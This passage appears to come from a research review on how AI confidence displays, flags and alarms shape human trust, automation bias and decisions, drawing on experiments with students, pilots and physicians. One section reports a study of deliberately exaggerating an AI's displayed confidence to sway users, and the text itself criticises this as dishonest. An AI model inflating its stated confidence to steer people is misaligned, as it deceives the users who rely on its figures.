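Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Guessing at random among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought their AI was well calibrated, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted it. This is unsurprising because even someone who knew the right answers could not reliably tell 70% accuracy from 80% after ten photographs.

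The wrong percentages still affected people's decisions. With the calibrated display, accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points between the first and final answers. It rose by only 7.2 points with the overconfident display and 6.5 points with the underconfident one.

The published averages also imply how many answers people changed. The counts in the table assume that people who changed an answer switched to the AI's. Each row covers one group's 1,260 judgements.

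| AI's average confidence | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| 70% | 238 | 88 | 150 |
| 80% | 236 | 145 | 91 |

Exaggerated confidence made people give up more right answers without helping them correct more of their own mistakes. Understated confidence made people change their answers less often, so they corrected 91 fewer mistakes but kept 23 more right answers.

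Li and colleagues report that overconfidence raised "misuse", or switching to wrong advice, from 28.2% to 41.3%. Judging by the counts, these are probably shares of all switches, so they don't mean that people accepted 41% of the AI's wrong answers.

All three groups became more accurate after seeing the AI's answers, so the wrong percentages reduced the benefit of the AI without cancelling it. Every participant saw a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong percentage is worse than showing none.

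### Telling people that the display is wrong

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tested whether people could adjust for incorrect displayed confidence. Before the practice photographs, they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the practice they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

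This time, 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI correctly identified the problem, as did 32 of the 42 with the underconfident AI, but their decisions hardly improved. People who knew that the AI was overconfident abandoned fewer right answers than in the first experiment (72, compared with 145), but they also corrected fewer wrong ones (173, compared with 236). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly better than the 7.2-point rise in the first experiment.

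These people could have subtracted ten points from each percentage to get the same information as the calibrated group. Instead, they seem to have concluded that the AI was bad at the task. Their trust in its predictions averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was equally accurate in both.

Participants had learned that the underconfident AI was right more often than its percentages implied, which was a reason to follow it more. But they did not follow it significantly more often, and trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment (4.4 compared with 5.0). Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill or motivation.

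The wording of the instructions may partly explain why people discounted the overconfident AI too heavily. To explain overconfidence, the researchers gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. This can't explain the other group's behaviour, because their example was an AI that claims 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. The comparison between the experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them, because the researchers did not assign people at random to one experiment or the other.

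If a company knows its AI's confidence scores are ten percentage points too high, lowering them would be better than warning people. Li and colleagues also consider calibrated scores the fundamental solution, but they still want people to know when an AI's confidence is unreliable.

### High confidence on the wrong answers

Adding ten points to every confidence percentage worsens a display's calibration but doesn't change its AUC. A display can do more damage if it shows high confidence for wrong answers and low confidence for right ones.

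Cabitza and his co-authors tested this with their 184 participants and 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI answered ten of the puzzles correctly. Its confidence matched its accuracy on eight of the 20, high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five the AI was "moderately confident". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points between their first and final answers on the matched puzzles, but by only two points on the reversed ones.

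When people had the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they usually switched if the AI expressed high confidence and usually kept their wrong answer if it expressed low confidence. When people were right and the AI was wrong, most kept their own answer, but more of them switched if the AI expressed high confidence.

The researchers call the matched puzzles "calibrated", although reversing the tags mainly damages discrimination, which is how well the tags separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of the 18-point difference may also come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same tags, and the ones with reversed tags may have been harder. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when an AI's confidence had better discrimination. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*,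 argue that discrimination is critical because high confidence can increase people's trust in an AI even when the AI is inaccurate.

### The case for exaggerating on purpose

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, an accurate percentage may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a deliberately exaggerated one could do better:

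1. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from, by moving a slider. They then saw advice with a confidence level and could move the slider again. About half the time, they left it where it was.
2. The researchers trained a model on these responses to predict how people react to advice.
3. They used the model to find the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate.
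4. They showed new participants either the original confidence or the altered one.

The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated (an ECE of 0.074). The researchers altered it with the formula

$$\text{displayed confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}$$

where $A$ is the logarithm of the odds for the advised answer. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the display shows the original confidence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, an original 60% becomes 80%, 70% becomes 86%, and no answer has less than 73%. The advised answer itself never changes.

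The altered confidence increased accuracy on nearly all four tasks. In a further British test with 50 people per task, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for city photographs. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

One possible explanation is that people give their own information too much weight, as Agarwal and colleagues found. The reader in the earlier example thinks there is a 30% chance that the Loire is longer than 1,000 km and sees an AI say "Yes, 85%". The reader should move to 71%. If they give their own evidence one and a half times its proper weight, they will move only to about 61%. To bring them to 71%, the AI would have to display about 90%.

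The same exaggeration would mislead a reader who already agreed with the AI. Someone who starts out 70% confident should move to 93%, but because they overweight their own evidence, they would reach 95% with the accurate figure and 97% with the exaggerated one. So a display can lead to more right answers while making people too sure of them.

The benefit also depends on whether the AI is clearly more accurate than the people it advises. Across the tasks in this study, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, and people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. In simulations, the gain from exaggeration fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Li and colleagues' simulated AI was only about five points more accurate than people working alone, which may be why exaggeration made their participants' decisions worse. The studies also differ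 in other ways. For example, Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their exaggeration to people's behaviour instead of adding a fixed amount.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study experts, and they assumed people would not change how they responded to the AI over time. Participants knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not learn which individual answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the displayed confidence was exaggerated.

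One objection to exaggerating confidence is that it is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead people, and they say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. People use a percentage for more than choosing an answer. For example, a patient who sees 90% instead of 85% may decide not to get a second opinion. Exaggeration probably also depends on people not knowing about it, since Li and colleagues' participants rejected more good advice once they knew the AI was overconfident. A company that earns money when people follow its advice also has an incentive to conclude that exaggeration benefits users.

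### Readers' confidence in themselves

Displayed confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. The experiment had three stages of 40 questions:

1. Participants answered alone and rated their confidence in each answer.
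2. They answered and rated their confidence, then saw an AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right on 80% of these questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%.
3. They answered alone again.

Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. In the second stage, the AI advised some participants, decided jointly with others, and made the decisions itself while the rest watched.

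In the second stage, participants' average self-confidence moved about 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's. Participants gave their own confidence on each question before they saw the AI's answer, so this shift must come from seeing the AI's answers to earlier questions. In the third stage, when participants no longer saw the AI's answers, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start.

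Feedback weakened the effect. Among people who learned whether they were right, the gap did not differ significantly between the first and third stages. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so people may pick up its confidence even when they only watch it decide.

Participants' own accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so becoming more confident made many of them less well calibrated. Someone who is right 64% of the time and feels 72% confident is overconfident by eight points, or by 14 if their confidence rises to 78%. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence would worsen their calibration. Moving towards it helped the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and could help the 44 who were underconfident, as long as they didn't move too far.

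Before people saw the AI, those who were more accurate were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the later stages, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.03, neither significantly different from zero.

The AI in this experiment was well calibrated, so its displayed confidence was accurate about the AI, but it may still have given most readers a less accurate picture of their own ability. An overconfident AI would presumably raise people's self-confidence further, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

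It's also hard to be sure that the AI's confidence caused the shift, because the study had no groups that saw different levels of confidence and no group that answered all 120 questions alone. Practice could have made people more confident without any AI. Practice wouldn't explain why some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, but unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second measurement. The researchers note that most participants started below the AI's level, so anything else that raised their confidence would have looked like alignment with the AI.

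Higher self-confidence may in turn make people less willing to take advice. Among participants who received AI advice, those with worse calibration rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate decisions, though they also followed wrong advice less often. The researchers think these people listened less because they had become surer of themselves. If that is right, an AI's high confidence could make a reader more likely to accept its current answer but less likely to accept later ones. The evidence is only correlational, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.35 in size.

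### When an AI supplies an answer and when it contradicts one

Two news stories in 2026 seemed to disagree about how AI advice affects confidence. In July, *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that people became more confident after wrong advice. In September, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reported that confidence fell. Both stories concern the effect of an AI's answer by itself, without a confidence display.

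The July story is about *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Some of the strongest models at the time got most of these questions right, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

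In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI and only 3% when they could consult it. Another experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence from 0 to 100. When accuracy did not affect their pay, people without the AI averaged 29.6 and those who could consult it averaged 75.9. This difference may arise partly because people who say "I don't know" report low confidence. But the group without the AI gave that answer to only 17% of the questions. Even if they rated all of those at zero, their remaining answers would average only about 36.

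People with access to the AI were also less accurate. In the experiments that scored correctness, when participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

Small payments helped a little. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without payments. Accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but confidence barely changed, at 73.5. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. Without payments, people who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who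 saw no advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers how much people feel they need to know before responding. A low-confidence tag on the wrong answers might have brought back some "I don't know" responses, but the researchers did not test one.

The September story is about an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August. According to Salvador, 440 people had a short conversation with another player and predicted how much money that player had given them. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had set it above or below each person's prediction.

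People were less confident after seeing the estimate, especially if they rejected it. Their confidence also affected whether they accepted the estimate. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Every participant saw an estimate, so some of the fall in confidence could come from thinking about the question again.

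The two findings are compatible. Most of the people with film questions had no good answer until the AI gave them one, while the people in the money experiment already had an answer, which the AI contradicted. Someone who treats an AI's answer as evidence should become more confident in the first case and less confident in the second. For example, a reader who is 70% sure of an answer and sees an equally well-informed AI give the opposite answer with 70% confidence should end up 50% sure. A wrong AI answer can therefore make people who don't know the answer too confident and make people who do know it doubt themselves.

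### Trust after confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond over a series of 60 questions when they find out that a confident AI answer was wrong. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. For each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

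In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time throughout. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more answers like the first ten. After the confident errors, this group's bets averaged about five cents and 78% of its judgements were correct, compared with about seven cents and 89% in the control group.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. The table shows the average bets and the share of correct judgements before and after question 40.

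| Confident errors | Bet up to question 40 | Bet after question 40 | Correct up to question 40 | Correct after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five or more, bets stayed a cent or more below the control group's for the rest of the session, though people's judgements partly recovered as they relearned how to read the display. Because people could also bet that the AI was wrong, a low bet shows doubt about what the display means, which is not quite the same as distrust of the AI.

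The set-up probably made confident errors especially damaging. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the normal answers as calibrated, but right answers had confidence between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so confidence averaged about 57% although 70% of the answers were right. More importantly, every answer above 55% was right until the errors began, so people had reason to trust such answers before they saw five confident errors in a row. Real confidence displays are less reliable, so their users may have less trust to lose.

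Understated confidence also reduced people's later earnings. When the five unusual answers were right but shown with confidence between 10% and 40%, bets fell less than after confident errors. But people then earned 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents earned after confident errors and well below the control group's 5.2 cents.

These results are consistent with the finding that exaggerated confidence can improve decisions, because Vodrahalli and colleagues never told people which answers were wrong. They suggest the benefit might not last if people found out. Trust also fell sharply when Augenstein and colleagues revealed a single error. But chatbot users often never find out about errors, so an overconfident display could keep their trust for a long time.

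### Passing misplaced certainty on

None of these experiments measured whether people repeat a wrong answer to others, or how certain they sound when they do. The closest evidence comes from studies of people working in pairs, which Li and colleagues review in *As Confidence Aligns*. When two people made decisions together and shared how confident they were, their confidence tended to converge. This also happened when they decided separately but could see each other's answers and confidence, and the effect lasted after they stopped interacting.

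An AI's confidence could therefore spread from a reader to a friend who has never seen the display and would know less about where the claim came from. A reader who saw "85%" may say only "I'm pretty sure", or state the claim as a fact, and most people take a plain statement as confident.

The risk is greater when many people use the same chatbot. Suppose it gives an answer with 85% confidence, but only 60% of its answers at that level are right. Two readers each repeat the answer to the same colleague and say they are 85% sure. If the colleague has no prior opinion and assumes the two worked it out separately, multiplying their odds would make the colleague about 97% sure. But both readers are repeating the same chatbot answer, so the chance that it is right is still 60%.

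## Lessons from automated aids and alarms

Most experiments on misleading AI confidence are recent, but psychologists have spent decades studying pilots, plant operators, radiologists and others who use fallible systems that warn of problems or recommend actions.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking other available evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation that other evidence contradicts. With labeled AI answers, a reader might overlook a mistake because no label flagged it, or copy out a wrong answer marked 95% confident while a correct source is open in the next tab. Complacency is a related term for monitoring a system too little because it usually works.

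### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on these errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching some gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times.

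Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every mistake by checking them.

The table shows the average number of right responses. The last figure in the third row comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.

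| What the aid did | Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, but they did better overall because it was usually right. These figures imply that the aid would stop helping if it were right on fewer than about 80% of events, assuming people behaved the same way whatever its reliability.

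On average, the students thought the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. It seems that people can know that a system fails and still stop looking for its failures, which may be one reason why the warning "AI can make mistakes" has so little effect.

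In a second experiment, with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference. Neither did telling people that they must check each instruction or giving them a co-pilot. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce errors of omission. A plausible reason is that people can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but they have to watch the gauges all the time to catch a problem the aid doesn't announce.

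In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and shifts attention from the automated task to the ones they must do by hand. In automation bias, people may check only part of the evidence, or look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

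Automated aids are meant to save attention, so not every lapse is a failure of character or training. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because training and new procedures do not address all the causes of the behaviour.

### Why accurate systems produce mostly false alarms

How often a flag is right depends on how good the checker is and how common errors are. Suppose a checker flags 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the checker flags 240 of them and 70 of the 700 right answers, so 77% of its flags are right.

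Now suppose the company releases a better model and only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The same checker flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 30% of its flags are right. In general, if $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, $q$ the share of wrong answers that the checker flags and $f$ the share of correct answers that it flags,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q + p f}$$

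| Share of answers that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 98% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 99% |
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 99.8% |

The checker is equally good in every row, and a flag always multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by eight (0.8/0.1). But when errors are rare, those odds start so low that a flagged answer is still probably right.

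A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the 5% row, someone who looks up the 135 flagged answers will find 40 of the 50 errors without checking the other 865 answers. But about 70% of the flagged answers will be correct, and people may stop checking before they reach the errors.

For 77% of flags to be right again with the better model, the checker could flag only about 12 of the 950 correct answers, or 1.2% instead of 10%. Designers can reduce false flags by raising the cut-off for showing a flag, but the checker will then miss more errors. Makers of safety alarms often accept many false alarms because missing a fire is far worse than evacuating a building unnecessarily. Designers might well choose a different cut-off for a chatbot that gives recipes than for one that gives drug doses.

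### How people respond to false alarms and misses

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured it in a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of a chemical. The system showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. It caught 80% of the faulty containers but also showed red for 40% of the good ones.

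The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants knew these figures, had practised with feedback, and gained or lost points for each decision. They could not inspect a container themselves.

In the second half of the experiment, people acted on nearly all alarms when at least 70% were true, and on about 16% when only 10% were true. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

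Ignoring the alarms was often the best policy in this game, because a needless response was penalized as heavily as a missed fault. Another 16 of the 35 less sensibly responded to some alarms and ignored others, with no way to tell which were true. In the group with 30% true alarms, those who did this responded to 47% on average. Responding to a random 47% of the alarms would be right about 51% of the time, whereas ignoring them all would be right 70% of the time.

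Outside the laboratory, a missed fault usually does more harm than a needless check. For example, a patient should look up a drug dose that is flagged as wrong, even if the flag has only a 30% chance of being right.

In three further experiments, participants could check an alarm against other data before deciding. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, though the result depended on how much other work participants had. A flag on an AI answer may therefore stay more useful if it comes with an easy way to check the claim, because readers can then do that instead of simply believing or ignoring the flag.

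Misses affect people differently from false alarms. Participants in the first experiment mostly trusted the green lights, and only the group whose green lights were right 41% of the time overrode more than a tenth of them. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms affected both how people responded to alerts and how many precautions they took without one. The reliability of the aid's silence had no effect on how they responded to alerts.

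Manzey and colleagues note that the evidence on that point is mixed. If the point holds for AI answers, a checker that flags many sound sentences could make readers doubt the unflagged ones too. That would weaken the implied truth effect, but it would also make the checker less useful for deciding what to check.

### Graded alarms and updated confidence

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has more than one level of warning. It might show amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one, which makes it a simple confidence display.

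Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with on-off alarms while people also worked on another task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, followed its alarms more and did better on both tasks. Letting people check the alarms improved their decisions with either system, but checking reduced performance on the other task only with the on-off alarm. The best results came from a graded alarm that people could check.

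More levels seem to help further. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people made fewer wrong decisions with a three-stage alarm than with an on-off alarm, and the fewest with a four-stage alarm. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, exact percentages were not detectably better than three levels, so adding levels probably stops helping after the first few.

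In the chatbot example, 40 of the 135 flags for the better model mark real errors. Suppose the checker can divide these flags into 35 red ones, 25 of them right, and 100 amber ones, 15 of them right. A reader with time for 35 checks will find 25 errors by starting with the red flags, but only about ten if all 135 flags look the same. The colors help only if the checker's scores are good at separating real errors from false alarms.

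The nearest precedent for a percentage on an AI answer comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw the aid's confidence, which changed during the flight. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, describe a display that showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

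The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Updated confidence helps pilots decide when to follow the aid, while the overall figure works much like a general disclaimer.

This is encouraging for confidence displays, but the pilots had advantages that most chatbot users lack. They were highly trained, they faced one well-defined problem many times, and the aircraft's behaviour soon showed them whether their response was working. A reader who acts on a wrong answer marked 90% may get no similar sign that it was wrong.

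### Physicians with flawed advice from a chatbot

Trials with physicians show that automation bias also occurs with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

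*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a study in which physicians worked through six cases and about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of the cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment, and they put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect the three unaltered cases, the adjusted gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

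Automation bias explains only part of this gap. The errors replaced good advice, so even a physician who rejected every error would have lost the help that the other group received. Separating the two effects would take a third group with no AI. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

The physicians in the trial had no equivalent of the flight simulator's gauges, which were always right. They could use conventional resources, but had to decide which ones to consult and how to interpret them. In most AI products, the closest thing to a separate gauge is the list of sources, which is chosen by the same system that wrote the answer.

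In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from a system based on Llama 4 Scout, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

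Their response to the AI depended heavily on whether at least one citation seemed to support it:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues point out that the physicians resisted wrong advice in about 65% of cases overall, so they weren't deferring indiscriminately. It was also reasonable to give weight to supportive citations, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the rest. When a citation seemed supportive, switching changed 93 of the physicians' answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong.

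The gap between 35% and 92% probably overstates the effect of the citations. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously, even when told to judge the two separately. There were also only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Still, a wrong answer with a source that appears to back it is harder to resist than a faulty alarm beside a reliable gauge, because checking the source seems to confirm the error.

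### Where the comparison with alarms breaks down

Alarms are usually a light or a sound, while chatbots explain their answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make LLM advice more credible than older automated advice. It adds that a chatbot answers in the same voice on every subject, so people have few ways to judge advice they don't know how to verify. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increase belief without improving judgement, which is consistent with the idea, but they compared explanations with one another and not with an alarm.

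The format of an explanation also affects how people rely on it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) examined this among physicians in radiology. A summary of the study, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. Lists of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format. Seeing the steps that could be wrong may therefore help people catch errors.

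Flags on a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions are harder to learn from than a plant alarm, because the chatbot's error rate can vary by subject. A plant alarm watches one process with a fairly steady rate of faults, so operators can learn how often a red light means a real fault. A chatbot may be wrong on 5% of a person's cooking questions and 30% of their legal ones. With the checker from the earlier example, 30% of the flags on cooking answers would be right, compared with 77% on legal answers. Someone who has learned to ignore flags on cooking answers could then ignore a flag on an answer about a lease, even though that flag is probably right. A displayed percentage avoids this problem if it is calibrated separately for each subject, because it already reflects how often the chatbot is wrong on that subject.

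Chatbot users also get much less feedback than operators. Participants in the alarm experiment heard a buzzer after each wrong decision during practice and later saw the exact numbers of true and false alarms. A chatbot user learns that a flag was false only by looking up the claim. The cry-wolf effect might therefore develop mainly among readers who check claims and discover the false flags, while those who never check keep their initial opinion of the flags.

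Effort may matter more for AI output than it did in the plant simulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Checking a paragraph of legal advice takes far longer than glancing at a gauge, so these findings suggest that ordinary users will let more errors through than operators do.

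Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

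People with less expertise may also benefit most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the improvement. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash know less about medicine than any of these doctors, so a wrong answer would probably mislead them at least as often, though someone with no medical knowledge has no correct diagnosis of their own to abandon.

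## Whether displays lead people to check answers and decide better

Knowing exactly how likely an AI answer is to be right does not always help a reader make a better decision. A low probability is useful only if the reader has knowledge that the AI lacks or can look the answer up.

### When better belief can improve a decision

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, showing 90% confidence on 60 of them and 65% on the other 40, and both figures match its actual accuracy. Someone who always follows it gets 54 + 26 = 80 right. Someone who would get 70% of either group right without the AI can follow it on the 60 high-confidence questions and use their own answers on the other 40, which gives 54 + 28 = 82.

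A perfectly calibrated display, used perfectly, therefore adds only two right answers here. In general, if the display sorts questions into groups $g$, where $w_g$ is the share of questions in a group, $a_g$ the AI's accuracy there and $h_g$ the person's,

$$\text{gain over always following the AI} = \sum_g w_g \max(0,\, h_g - a_g)$$

If the person were right on only 60% of the 40 harder questions, the gain would be zero, because relying on the AI for all 100 would still be the better choice. This may be common, since questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

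People can do better if they know which of their own answers are likely to be right. Suppose a person feels sure on 20 of the 40 harder questions and gets 90% of them right, but guesses on the other 20 and gets 50% right. If the AI is 65% accurate on both sets, they do best by keeping their own answer only when they feel sure. This brings their total to 85 correct answers (54 on the easier questions, 18 on the harder ones they feel sure about, and 13 on the rest).

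Looking up answers can raise accuracy much more. Suppose a search gives the right answer 95% of the time. Someone who looks up the 40 doubtful answers and accepts the rest gets 92 right, 38 from searching and 54 from the AI. Looking up 40 answers at random gets 86 right, and following the AI every time gets 80. Half of the 12-point gain therefore comes from searching, and the other half from the display showing which answers to look up.

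### Confidence scores that changed trust but not accuracy

An early experiment found that people can respond sensibly to confidence scores without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from eight facts whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants practised on 20 cases, then made 40 predictions. Each time, they made their own prediction, chose between it and the AI's, and then learned which was right. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

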